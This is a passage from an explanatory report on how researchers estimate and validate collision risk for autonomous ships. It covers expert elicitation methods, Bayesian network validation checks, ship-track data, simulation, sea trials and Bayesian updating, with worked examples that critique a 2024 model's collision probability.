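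A lack of evidence that the methods are more accurate doesn't show that they are worse. Rae and Alexander also limit their criticism to forecasting, whereas a network can help engineers to lay out their assumptions. They find mixed evidence on whether breaking a question into parts, as a fault tree does, improves the answer. Specialists can each judge the parts they know, and small errors may cancel out. But the breakdown can be wrong, and an expert who only rates its parts can't point that out. In the 2024 study, experts helped to review the factors and the tree, which partly answers this objection.

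### Five experts and an underwater vehicle

Researchers can rarely compare experts' estimates for a new kind of vehicle with what happened later. *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments* (Brito and Dawson, 2020) does so for the ISE Explorer, an autonomous underwater vehicle that surveys beneath Arctic sea ice. Trials had revealed 54 faults. In January 2010, five experts, among the vehicle's most experienced developers and users, received training in probability and then agreed on how likely each planned repair was to eliminate its fault.

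The team then recorded which faults came back during 20 missions by two identical vehicles in 2010 and 2011. In July 2011 a nearly identical panel looked back at the repairs and reported, among other things, whether the team had carried them out and how much work they took. The published list has 45 entries. The table below sorts them by the experts' original probability and by the work done. (Brito and Dawson give the work in person-months, but the values would then add up to many decades, so they are probably hours.)

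| Experts' probability that the repair would work | Up to 4 hours of work | More than 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 6 faults, 5 came back | 9 faults, none came back |
| Above 0.5 | 9 faults, none came back | 21 faults, none came back |

The experts' estimates were informative, since none of the 30 faults that they expected to be fixed came back. But they were not enough to separate the five that came back from the ten others with low ratings. Brito and Dawson fitted a regression for the probability that a fault stays away:

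ln(p / (1 − p)) = 6.67 × experts' probability + 0.865 × effort

Raising the experts' probability by 0.1 roughly doubles the odds that the fault does not recur, and each extra unit of repair effort multiplies those odds by about 2.4. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 8. Brito and Dawson conclude that the experts neglected the effort a repair would need, much as people underestimate how long their own projects will take.

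The list suggests a simpler explanation for some of the failures. For three of the five faults that came back, the team had not made the agreed repair or any other. The experts had estimated whether a repair would work, but nobody had asked them how likely the team was to make it.

Brito and Dawson also report that the experts tended to underestimate risk, but the 45 ratings alone do not show this. Together, the ratings imply that about 13 faults would remain unfixed. Only five recurred, but an unfixed fault may stay hidden for 20 missions. The sample is also small, and three of the five faults recurred on the same three missions, so those three faults may share a cause.

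For surface ships, the study supports asking people who have built or operated a particular ship about specific faults that trials have already revealed. Respondents to the 2024 survey instead judged general categories, such as coding errors, for remotely controlled ships as a class. A Bayesian network could also have separate nodes for whether the company carries out a repair and whether the repair works, which the underwater panel combined in a single number. Even a good panel can judge only the faults it knows about, and by the second workshop the Explorer had developed 32 new ones, more than a third of all those found by then.

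### Weighting experts by test questions

If experts differ in accuracy, an analyst can test them and give the better ones more weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, the classical model, at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the researchers already know or will soon learn.

For each question, an expert gives three values. The true figure should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the highest. The three values create four bands, and over many questions the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With M questions, the method compares the observed shares s with these expected shares p:

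D = 2M × Σ s × ln(s/p)

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert can score well by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrow ranges. If a range lies in the centre of the plausible values and covers a share w of them, its informativeness is

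0.9 × ln(0.9/w) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/(1 − w))

Suppose that three experts answer ten questions about how often ships' sensors missed other vessels in past trials. The patterns of answers come from Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, and the widths of the ranges are invented:

| Expert | True values in each band | Accuracy | Share of plausible values covered | Informativeness | Weight |
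|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 50% | 0.37 | 49% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 30% | 0.79 | 51% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 10% | 1.76 | 0% |

For expert A, D is 20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89, which gives an accuracy score of 0.83. Each expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times informativeness, so B's narrower ranges make up for a lower accuracy score. Expert C's ranges missed the true value six times out of ten, so C's accuracy score falls below a cutoff of 0.05 and C gets no weight.

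The three experts then judge whether a new ship's sensors will miss more than 20 vessels in 1,000 foggy encounters. A considers this 70% likely, B 90% and C 5%. With equal weights, the panel's probability is 55%. With performance weights it is 0.49 × 0.70 + 0.51 × 0.90, or about 80%.

Ten questions are few for a decision that changes the answer this much. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into the gap between 0.83 and 0.39, and recommend at least 15 questions for a typical workshop. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights many times, using 13 of the questions each time. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the total weight to all of it.

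### Do good scores carry over?

Performance weights got a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Cooke and colleagues set the performance weights using about 80% of the test questions and compared the two methods on the rest. Performance weights scored better because they gave narrower ranges, although their average accuracy was slightly lower than that of equal weights (0.43 against 0.54).

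Differences between experts also seem to be more than luck. The researchers randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if only chance separated the experts.

Much of the benefit comes from simply asking for ranges. When the researchers averaged the experts' middle values, the typical error was 1.46 times as large as when they combined the experts' distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as when they weighted the distributions by performance. Weighting by performance therefore reduced the error by only about another 12%. A survey like the one from 2024 could gain most of the improvement by asking for ranges.

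The dispute over the classical model is about whether skill on test questions carries over to the questions that matter. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, maintain that only experiments will settle the value of weighting experts unequally. As Rae and Alexander summarise their objection, test questions mostly measure skill at expressing probabilities, so someone who knows little about ships but is good with probabilities could outscore a knowledgeable but overconfident captain. Cooke answers that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration fails to carry over. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, adds that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation did not use the extensive performance data already in the public domain.

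The 42 successes show that skill carries over from some test questions to others in the same study, but not that it carries over to a quantity nobody has observed. For autonomous ships, that quantity may be very different from the test questions. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same field whose answers will appear soon after the survey, such as unpublished results of a sea trial. A good score on those would be relevant to estimates of sensor failures, but much less relevant to estimates of piracy.

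### Group protocols: SHELF and IDEA

Other methods rely on structured discussion. The underwater vehicle panel used one of these, the University of Sheffield's SHELF protocol, to judge how likely each fault was to cause the loss of the vehicle. The experts agree on the lowest and highest plausible values, and then each privately gives a median and quartiles, which divide the probability into four equal parts. A facilitator plots the results so that the experts can explain their differences, and the group then agrees on one distribution. Discussion brings out reasons that a questionnaire would miss, but a confident speaker may persuade the others of a wrong estimate.

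The IDEA method (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is meant to limit that risk. Experts make private estimates, see one another's answers, discuss them and then revise their own in private. The analyst combines the revised answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate and their confidence that the range contains the truth. Hanea, McBride and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that there is general agreement that structured group work reduces bias, but continuing disagreement about how best to combine the answers.

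Studies of autonomous surface ship collisions do not appear to have used the classical model, SHELF or IDEA. Chang and colleagues combined nine experts' beliefs by evidential reasoning, and one of the Istanbul studies gave more weight to experts considered more reliable, which is different from testing them. Li and colleagues used an online form. Cooke and colleagues discourage sending questionnaires to many experts when the aim is to measure uncertainty, and prefer interviews or supervised meetings. These take more time and need an analyst who can explain the statistics.

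### The case for using the estimates anyway

Hänninen (2014), in *Bayesian networks for maritime traffic accident prevention*, accepts that it may be hard to get probabilities from maritime experts and that validating the models can be tricky. Hänninen still considers the networks well suited to maritime safety, because accident data are scarce and of uneven quality, and a network can combine them with expert knowledge and change as evidence arrives. *Bayesian network model of maritime safety management*, by Hänninen, Valdez Banda and Kujala, takes its probabilities from both experts and historical data. An expert's estimate can therefore serve as a starting point, but updating can correct it only with what somebody observes, so the estimate for radar failure would improve long before the one for physical attack.

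Rankings may also be more reliable than the probabilities behind them. If respondents overstated every probability tenfold, the order of the causes would not change. The underwater vehicle is some evidence for this, since all five faults that recurred were among the 15 with the lowest ratings. For crewed ships, Hänninen and Kujala (2012) found in *Influences of variables on ship collision probability* that the most influential variables in a collision network seemed plausible, although some of the influences differed from those in the literature.

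The ranking of causes is reliable only if the experts' errors are similar for all of them. In the 2024 survey, the gap between heavy traffic, which has the highest prior, and failure to give way is probably too wide to be chance, but many factors close together in the ranking could easily change places. Errors are also likely to differ between subjects, because a panel made up largely of mariners should judge traffic better than software. If the respondents were right about everything except coding errors, which they understated threefold, the prior for coding errors would be 0.0078 instead of 0.0026, and the factor would move from 20th place to second.

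## How can a model be tested when there are almost no collisions to test it on?

Researchers can test a network learned from accident reports on reports they held back. Nobody has such reports for autonomous ships, so researchers usually change the inputs instead and check that the network responds sensibly.

### The three axioms

Maritime researchers have settled on a check with three parts, which they call axioms. In the version that Li and colleagues used for the 2024 model, they are:

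1. A slight change in the probability of a cause should change the probability of its effect.
2. The influence of each cause should stay consistent as its probability varies.
3. Changing several causes together should have more influence than changing only some of them.

The team applied them to the node for a harsh natural environment, raising the priors of low visibility, bad weather and swell by up to 20 percentage points, separately and together. Raising one prior by 20 points brought the node's probability to between 11.5% and 12%, and raising all three by 20 points brought it to 30.1%. Equal increases in the priors raised the node's probability by equal amounts. The researchers concluded that these results support the model's reliability and validity.

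They could not have found anything else. Let z be the prior of one cause, and suppose that the causes are independent, as they are in this model. Then

P(effect) = P(effect | cause absent) + z × [P(effect | cause present) − P(effect | cause absent)]

This is a straight line in z. *A framework for risk analysis of maritime transportation systems* (Goerlandt and Montewka, 2015) uses the same property to analyse a network of tanker collisions. In a noisy-OR table with positive link probabilities, a cause always makes the effect more likely, so the bracket is positive and the line slopes upwards, which satisfies the first axiom. The second axiom holds because the line is straight, and the third because raising each further prior increases the probability again. The same argument applies to the collision at the top of the tree.

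Any other numbers would therefore have passed too. The last column below shows the node recalculated with deliberately unrealistic inputs: low visibility half the time, bad weather once in 10,000 cases, swell in 30%, and link probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.2.

| Change in the priors | 2024 model | Silly inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.0% | 6.5% |
| Low visibility up 5 points | 3.71% | 6.53% |
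| Bad weather up 5 points | 3.59% | 10.7% |
| Swell up 5 points | 3.73% | 7.5% |
| All three up 5 points | 8.87% | 11.7% |

The check does catch some mistakes. If someone had swapped the "present" and "absent" rows of a table, raising the prior would have lowered the probability of the effect. If someone had left out an arrow, the probability would not have changed. Engineers call this verification, which means looking for errors in how the model was built. Validation means checking whether the model represents the real system well enough.

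Directional checks are more informative when a network can fail them. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) describes a network of customers' intentions to use Ayurvedic care, with probability tables supplied by a language model. The researchers drew eleven predictions from theories of health behaviour, and the network met seven. It did not meet the prediction that a favourable attitude alone leads to a strong intention, for example. The researchers called the rejected predictions "interpretable rather than pathological" and still counted the exercise as support. A stricter test would have fixed in advance how many failures were too many. *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks* (2013) instead recommends looking for problems on which the network fails.

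### Does it look right to experts?

Li and colleagues also claimed face validity, meaning that the model looks right to people who know the subject. They compared it with earlier research and found that its risk factors "cover all possible areas" and that the relationships between them match current understanding. They cited three studies for this agreement, but they had also drawn the risk factors partly from those studies, so some agreement was to be expected.

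Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, consider face validity the weakest kind of validity. Modellers often check it by asking the experts who built a network whether it looks right, and experts rarely disagree with their own judgement. A better test would be to split the panel and have one half judge the network the other half built. The 2024 team had 34 respondents and could have done this. If there are only a few experts, the analyst can ask them to criticise their own answers as a rival would.

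The two researchers developed their framework while modelling how passengers pass through Australian airports. They borrowed it from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, which also deals with quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. It has seven kinds of validity, which they apply to a network's structure, to the states of its nodes and to its probabilities. The last column is an assessment for autonomous ships, not part of their framework:

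| Kind of validity | Question | Can an autonomous-ship model meet it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the model fit into an established field? | Yes, there is a large literature on ship collisions |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Yes, if the experts are not the ones who built it |
| Content | Does it contain all the relevant factors and states, and only those? | Partly; lists can be compared, but unknown causes stay unknown |
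| Concurrent | Does part of it behave like the same part of another network, preferably one based on data? | For parts such as weather or radar |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Partly, but many of the models share sources |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of other systems? | Yes, though researchers seldom try |
| Predictive | Does it behave like the real system? | Not for collisions, except under extreme conditions |

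In one test of discriminant validity, experts try to pick the genuine model out of several versions. This would be easy to run on the 2024 model. A researcher could show its published priors to mariners who took no part in the survey, alongside lists with the same 27 numbers shuffled among the factors. If the mariners chose the real list no more often than by chance, it would be hard to argue that the ratings reflect much professional knowledge.

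A model can be tested without accident data under extreme conditions, where the right answer is obvious. If there are no passengers at the airport, the network should be certain that the airport processes none. Similarly, a collision model should give zero probability of striking another ship in an empty sea. The 2024 model has no node for the presence of another ship, so an analyst can only set heavy traffic to "absent". With equal links, that reduces the collision probability by about 7%, to roughly 1.8%. The remaining probability comes from causes such as coding errors and pirates, which in this model can produce a collision with no other ship nearby. The model fails this test, though it passed the three axioms.

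### Testing on single accidents

A few researchers have tested their networks on individual real accidents. Vojković, Kuzmanić Skelin and colleagues built a network of 30 variables for groundings of small passenger ships in the Adriatic, mostly from expert judgement (*The Development of a Bayesian Network Framework with Model Validation*). They then entered the circumstances of two groundings, of the *Zlatni Zal* in 2017 and the *Cicero* in 2019. The probability of grounding rose by 2 percentage points for the *Zlatni Zal* and 22 for the *Cicero*. They write that the network would have issued a warning before both accidents.

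Two points is a weak warning, and the study did not check how often the network would warn ships that arrived safely. If it warned on 40% of all voyages regardless of danger, it would flag both groundings 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Including safe voyages on the same routes would have made the test much harder to pass by luck.

The team also worked backwards from each grounding to its possible causes. They entered the known circumstances, then the grounding itself, and picked out every unobserved factor that became more likely to be in its harmful state at both steps. For the *Cicero*, the only such factor was navigational error, which agrees with the official report that a decision by the person operating the ship was to blame. For the *Zlatni Zal*, where the authorities blamed the captain's recklessness, there were seven, with loss of control the strongest and human error among the others.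 But the modellers had deliberately emphasised human and organisational factors, and both reports blamed a person, so a grounding caused by engine failure would have been a harder test.

Tecklenburg and Sill Torres (2025), in *Validation of Human Centred Bayesian Networks*, tried several validation methods on a network about ships that cut the power cable of an offshore wind farm with their anchors. In their original scenario, a drifting ship dropped its anchor to stop itself. In a conversation of about an hour, a former captain told them that this was unrealistic, so they changed the scenario to one in which an unsecured anchor runs out after a human error. Varying the priors would not have revealed the mistake.

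Their test on a real case is less convincing. In October 2023 the container ship *NewNew Polar Bear* dragged its anchor across the Baltic seabed and damaged a gas pipeline and two telecommunications cables. Before the researchers entered the circumstances, the model gave a 99% probability that the cable was intact. Afterwards, it gave a 55% probability that the cable was cut. But the circumstances included the anchor hitting the cable, and in a separate test, changing that node alone lowered the probability of an intact cable from 100% to 14%. They also entered the season as spring, although the incident happened in October.

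### How often do researchers validate?

Tecklenburg and Sill Torres counted about 78 journal papers on maritime Bayesian networks between 2018 and 2022. They also cite a 2024 literature review by Animah, which found 115 relevant papers from 2000 to 2022. Only 76 of these, about two thirds, did any validation, usually by a single method. Of those 76, 55 used sensitivity analysis, which tests how a model's output changes when its inputs are varied.

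*Validation of risk analysis for ship collision in narrow waters* (2021) proposes a fuzzy Bayesian network to address the difficulty of validating risk analyses, but it too tests the network with three axioms and sensitivity analyses. Vojković and colleagues attribute this practice to a lack of established measures that work with scarce data. That explains why researchers do not calculate an accuracy score, but they could still consult an independent captain or compare the model's results with the accident rate of existing ships, since both checks need little data.

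### Comparing 1.9% with crewed ships

For crewed ships, the total number of collisions is roughly known. Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026), an insurer's annual report, counts 260 vessel collisions worldwide in 2025 among ships over 100 gross tons. The world fleet has roughly 110,000 ships of that size, so

260 / 110,000 ≈ 0.0024 per ship-year

If each of the 260 is an event involving two such ships, the rate per ship doubles to 0.0047. A crewed ship is therefore in a reported collision about once in 210 to 420 years, depending on how the 260 are counted. This estimate is crude because the two counts may not cover quite the same types of ship, and owners do not report every minor collision.

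Because the 0.0192 has no unit, the next table compares two readings of it, again with an invented 50 voyages a year:

| Reading of 0.0192 | Collisions per ship-year | Compared with crewed ships |
|---|---|---|
| Per year | 0.019 | 4 to 8 times as many |
| Per voyage | 0.96 | 200 to 400 times as many |

Even if the figure is yearly, it would be striking, because the MASS Code expects autonomous ships to be as safe as conventional ones. Li and colleagues do not compare their result with the collision rate of conventional ships. Under-reporting could explain the gap if only one collision in four to eight reached the insurers' statistics, but autonomous ships might also be more dangerous.

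Thirteen of the model's 27 factors, such as bad weather, heavy traffic and neglected maintenance, also apply to crewed ships, which allows a fairer comparison. If the respondents' ratings of these factors hold for crewed ships too, the 13 factors alone give a collision probability of about 1.0%. This calculation sets all link probabilities to 0.54, the value that reproduces the published total. The result is two to four times the recorded rate, even without the crew-related causes that the researchers removed, such as poor lookout. Unless most collisions go unreported, the method seems to overestimate the probability even for ships with a long history.

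Researchers could test a whole study this way by having the same panel rate the causes of collisions on crewed ships, then putting the answers through the same fuzzy conversion, gates and links. If the result was far outside the range of 0.0024 to 0.0047, the method would need correction before they applied it to a ship without an accident record.

A yearly collision probability of 1.9% would also be fairly easy to refute at sea. If it were correct, the chance of no collision in n ship-years would be 0.9808^n, which falls below 5% at 155 ship-years. Thirty-one remotely controlled ships could reach that in five years, whereas showing that a fleet stays below 1 in 1,000 a year takes about 3,000 ship-years.

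### Ranges instead of single numbers

The simplest way to show the uncertainty in the 0.0192 is to enter a range for each input and report a range for the result. In the 2024 model this takes only two calculations, one with every input at its lowest value and one with every input at its highest, because the collision probability rises with every prior and every link. If each link could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and each prior anywhere from half to twice its published value, the collision probability would range from about 0.4% to about 8%. An autonomous ship would be about as safe as a crewed one at the low end of that range and at least 17 times as dangerous at the high end.

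Working backwards from an accident is harder, because the lowest posterior may need some inputs at their highest values. Credal networks are designed for this. They are Bayesian networks whose tables may contain ranges, and the software searches for the smallest and largest answers consistent with them. Take the two-variable network of fog and sensor failure, with fog in 10% of encounters. Instead of saying that sensors fail 20% of the time in fog and 2% in clear weather, an engineer might say 10% to 30% and 1% to 5%. The posterior probability of fog after a failure is lowest if sensors cope well with fog and badly with clear weather:

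0.10 × 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.18

It is highest in the reverse case:

0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.77

The single-number version gave 0.53. An investigator who saw the range 0.18 to 0.77 would know that the engineer's knowledge is not enough to tell whether fog was the more likely condition.

Chen (2020) built a credal network from collision investigation reports and expert judgement in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis for Ship Collision*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology. The reports were too few and too incomplete for exact probabilities, so the network gives a range for the chance that a dangerous encounter ends in a collision. Details of the encounter, such as the direction of the other ship, had some influence on the result, but human and organisational factors had more.

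A probability range can look the same whether its limits come from thousands of observations or from a guess. Goerlandt and Montewka therefore assess in writing the evidence behind each part of the network and note whether each assumption probably overstates or understates the risk. They combine this with a sensitivity analysis, and where a part has weak evidence and a strong influence on the result, they rerun the network with a different assumption. A panel of reviewers sees all of this, while decision makers get only a probability range and an overall rating of the evidence. Goerlandt and Montewka present the result as one input to a broader decision, not as proof that a risk is acceptable.

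Their example was oil spills from tanker collisions in the Gulf of Finland, but the procedure would also suit the 2024 model. An obvious second run would replace the OR gate at the top of its tree with an AND gate, and the new result could be reported beside the 1.92%.

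## Can traffic data, simulation and sea trials replace expert estimates?

A model that fails such checks needs better numbers, and engineers can get some of them from recorded ship tracks, simulated encounters and sea trials instead of from experts. Each source measures something different, so each can supply only some of the numbers in a Bayesian network.

### What ship tracks measure

Large ships broadcast their position, course and speed through the automatic identification system (AIS), and receivers on land and on satellites record the signals. Analysts can use these records to count every passage through a strait, including safe ones that never appear in accident reports, and to calculate how close any two ships came.

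The counts feed the calculation that Guo and colleagues used for the canal ferry, which multiplies two factors:

collisions per year = geometric collisions per year × causation probability

The expected number of collisions is the number that would happen if no ship took evasive action, multiplied by the chance that avoidance fails. This multiplication serves the same purpose as the AND gate missing from the 2024 tree.

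Suppose that a ship crosses a shipping lane at right angles, and that another ship passes along the lane every 24 minutes. All the ships are 150 metres long and sail at 12 knots, or 6.2 metres per second, so each takes about 24 seconds to clear the crossing point, ignoring the ships' width. If neither ship takes avoiding action, they collide when they reach the point less than 24 seconds apart, in either order. That window of about 49 seconds is 3.4% of the 24 minutes, so a ship that crosses 100 times a year has 3.4 of these "geometric" collisions a year. If avoidance fails once in 10,000 times, it has 0.00034 actual collisions a year, or about one every 2,900 years.

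AIS records can supply the figure of 3.4, and a node for "another ship on a collision course" could take its prior from them. They reveal much less about the causation probability of 1 in 10,000. A track shows that a ship turned, but not whether its radar had failed or its lookout had noticed the danger late. A causation probability measured on crewed ships would also reflect how their crews behave, so it may not apply to autonomous ships.

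Near misses are far more common than collisions, so they could show sooner whether a stretch of water is dangerous. Çelik, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating geometric and causation probability approaches into Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, review studies that used AIS records to map near misses off Portugal and to recognise evasive manoeuvres. Someone still has to decide how close counts as a near miss. Three of the studies they cite score encounters from 0 to 1 on similar measures, but recommend evasive action at 0.6, 0.667 and 0.7. The number of near misses per collision may also be different for autonomous ships than for crewed ones. A ship whose software holds a course precisely might pass other ships more closely, which would add near misses without necessarily adding collisions. AIS records also omit near misses with small boats that have no transmitter.

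### Thirty-nine minutes before a collision

Çelik and colleagues aim to combine the geometric and causal approaches in a dynamic Bayesian network that follows an encounter minute by minute. They trained it on the tracks of the tanker *Sanchi* and the bulk carrier *CF Crystal*, which collided in the East China Sea on 6 January 2018. The data begin 39 minutes before impact, when the ships were about 14 nautical miles apart.

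The network has five factors. Three are the distance between the ships, how close they will come if neither changes course or speed, and how soon they will reach that point. The other two are the minute-to-minute changes in the other ship's relative bearing and in the ratio of the two speeds. The researchers used the tree-augmented method to learn the arrows between the factors.

Training also requires a risk value for every minute, which no instrument records. The researchers set risk to rise linearly from 0 at the start to 1 at the collision and divided it into five levels from "very low" to "very high". Risk in this network is therefore the share of the 39 minutes that had passed. For example, if the ships are due to pass within 0.6 nautical miles, the network gives "very high" risk a probability of 41.2%, which matches 7 minutes out of 17.

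To follow an encounter, the software takes the previous eight minutes of data and counts how often each factor moved from one state to another. At minute 17, the closest approach was more than 27 minutes away in 29% of the recent readings and between 16 and 27 minutes away in the other 71%. The readings had moved only from the first range to the second, so applying the same transitions repeatedly changed the shares to 0% and 100%. Using several minutes of data also limits the effect of a bad signal. When the researchers falsified a ship's position in another encounter, the probability of "medium" risk fell from 68% to 52%, but "medium" remained the most likely level.

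On the training accident, the network's most likely risk level reached "low" at minute 8, "medium" at 17, "high" at 25 and "very high" at 33. The training labels change at about minutes 7, 15, 24 and 32, so the network mostly reproduced what it had learned, a minute or two late.

The researchers then ran the network on four real encounters that did not end in a collision. In one crossing, its estimate of high risk fell as the expected passing distance grew, while a conventional fuzzy index kept rising, so the network gave the more sensible warning. In a head-on encounter, both ships turned to starboard, as the collision rules require, yet the network's probability of "very high" risk peaked at 65% during the other ship's turn. This weakness comes from the training accident, in which the bearing changed suddenly just before the impact, so a sharp turn raises the network's risk estimate even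 when the turn prevents a collision.

A network like this could help a ship decide which of several nearby vessels to deal with first, and the researchers tried it on a simulated encounter with three. But it has no nodes for fog, sensor failure or a shore operator's workload, so it cannot estimate the causation probability. More accident records would improve the training data, but Çelik and colleagues cite earlier work that found them scarce and hard to match with AIS tracks.

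### Ships passing a wind farm

In *Realising advanced risk assessment of vessel traffic flows near offshore wind farms*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2020) estimated the risk that ships would hit turbines off the south coast of China. They collected 638 ship tracks from four weeks of each season in 2017 and kept the 590 complete ones. They used software to learn a network of ten variables from these tracks, including ship type, speed, season and closest distance to the turbines. They then used their judgement to delete arrows that made no sense, such as one between a ship's width and its passing distance.

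According to the finished network, about 18% of ships passed within half a nautical mile of the wind farm. In cross-validation, it identified ship type correctly in 77% of cases overall, but in only half for service vessels.

The tracks could not show how likely a ship at that distance is to hit a turbine, so three experts graded the probability, from "very low" to "highly frequent", for 48 combinations of ship type, season and distance. For a service vessel passing within half a mile in winter, their combined rating was 66% "frequent" and 32% "highly frequent". Yu and colleagues had objected that general causation probabilities may not suit a particular stretch of water. Their experts' ratings do suit the water they studied, but they cannot be converted into collisions per year because the grades have no rates attached.

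The traffic data were still useful for setting priorities, because they would show an authority that the most dangerous case examined was also a common one. Of the ten cases the researchers examined, a large cargo ship sailing fast within half a mile in summer had the highest risk score, and 63 of the 590 tracks were similar to it.

### What simulated encounters measure

A simulator can estimate how often a particular collision avoidance system fails in a particular kind of encounter, which is one row of a conditional probability table. *JaxNaviSim* (2026) describes a simulator built from recorded traffic. In 7,600 test episodes, a trained navigation model collided with 2,069 vessels when run by one method and 94 when run by another, counting each vessel once per episode. Ships at anchor accounted for 89% of the collisions under the first method.

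The study also counts the vessels the model encountered, so collision rates can be calculated. Under the first method, the model hit more tankers than cargo ships (1,059 against 785), but it met about twice as many tankers, so its collision rate with them was lower (0.64% against 0.98%). Under the better method, both rates were about 1 in 3,000. The 22-fold difference in collisions between the two methods came from changing how the same model ran, so a result from such a test applies only to the exact version of the software tested.

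The rates also depend on which encounters go into the test. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) sorts the ways of building them into three groups: using navigation rules and expert knowledge, sampling real traffic from AIS records, and generating encounters by machine learning. It finds that there is still no systematic way to produce many varied dangerous encounters while keeping traffic realistic. Real traffic contains few dangerous encounters. Designers can add more, but then nobody knows how often the added ones happen at sea.

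In practice, tests combine several kinds of scenario. The Dutch research institute MARIN ran a commercial navigation system through 55 benchmark scenarios from DNV, along with AIS-based traffic, random encounters and cases written by experts, according to MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026). *Stress testing* looks only for failures. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a search program changes the routes of the other ships to find cases where the system under test collides. The researchers knew that this system could not account for several threatening ships at once, and such a search can show which encounters turn that weakness into a collision. Because the program looks for the worst cases, the share of searched cases that end in a collision is not a collision rate.

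AIS records can correct for an unrepresentative test. Suppose that half the test encounters involve one other ship and half involve several, and that the system fails in 0.01% of the first group and 2% of the second. Its overall failure rate in the test is 1.0%. If traffic records show that only 5% of real encounters involve several ships, the rate at sea is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0011

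or about a ninth of the test figure. The analyst still has to choose the groups. The simulator's designers also have to decide how well radar works in heavy rain and how other crews respond, and a wrong assumption about either affects every run.

Assessing the results may also require expert judgement. Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme requires an autonomous ship to avoid the other ship safely in every one-on-one encounter and not to endanger the crewed ships around it. Captains currently judge whether simulated manoeuvres meet these requirements, according to *Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* (Kokubun, 2026). It is hard to judge from distance alone whether a manoeuvre would alarm another ship's crew.

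Tests of single components can directly supply failure probabilities for a fault tree. In *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*, Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues (2023) analysed B ZERO, a German system meant to navigate a cargo ship for up to eight hours with an empty bridge and the crew still aboard. They based the software's failure probabilities on preliminary component tests and expert opinion, and took most of the other probabilities from the literature. They list a 2.6% probability that collision avoidance fails and a 4.8% probability that the handover to the crew fails.

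Across the two starting events studied, blackout and machinery failure, the collision probability was 41% lower with B ZERO than with a conventional bridge. The researchers attribute this to the fact that both the system and the crew have to fail before a collision happens. After a blackout, though, a collision was about three times as likely with B ZERO, because the system loses power and cannot warn the crew in time.

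### What sea trials add

Trials on the water replace the simulator's assumptions with real waves, sensors and vessels, but they provide far fewer encounters. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters between two quarter-scale vessels, with no collisions or breaches of the rules. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, twenty encounters without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Both vessels also ran the same planning software, so in the head-on encounters each could do half of the avoiding and correctly rely on the other to do the rest. The skipper of a fishing boat might be less predictable.

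Full-size ships have also avoided other vessels in busy water. In an older trial that MarineLink reported, the *Suzaku* made 107 automatic avoidance manoeuvres on one voyage from Tokyo Bay. Even if every manoeuvre succeeded and the outcomes were independent, the trial would rule out only failure rates above about 2.8%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000, the figure in the shipping lane example, would take about 30,000 successes in a row.

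Commercial service will add experience more steadily. By March 2026, three autonomous ships in Japan (a ferry, a container ship and a vehicle carrier) had passed inspection and entered service, according to The Nippon Foundation (2026). The foundation expects data from the programme to be used when the MASS Code becomes binding.

### Updating an expert estimate

An analyst can combine such evidence with the experts' view instead of choosing between them. One common method treats the experts' view as if they had already seen a collisions in b ship-years. After k more collisions in n more ship-years, the estimated rate is

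(a + k) / (b + n)

This is Bayes' rule for a constant collision rate, with a gamma distribution as the prior. Take the 2024 model's 0.0192 as a rate per ship-year, although the paper gives no unit. One collision in 52 ship-years gives this rate, and so do ten collisions in 520. The two views respond very differently to the same evidence:

| Experts' view is worth | Rate before | After 100 ship-years, no collision | After 100 ship-years, one collision | After 1,000 ship-years, no collision |
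|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 ship-years | 0.0192 | 0.0066 | 0.0132 | 0.0010 |
| 520 ship-years | 0.0192 | 0.0161 | 0.0177 | 0.0066 |

Lowering the estimate to 0.0047, the higher of the two rough rates for crewed ships, would take about 160 ship-years without a collision in the first case and 1,600 in the second. The three Japanese ships would need 33 years to accumulate the first 100 ship-years.

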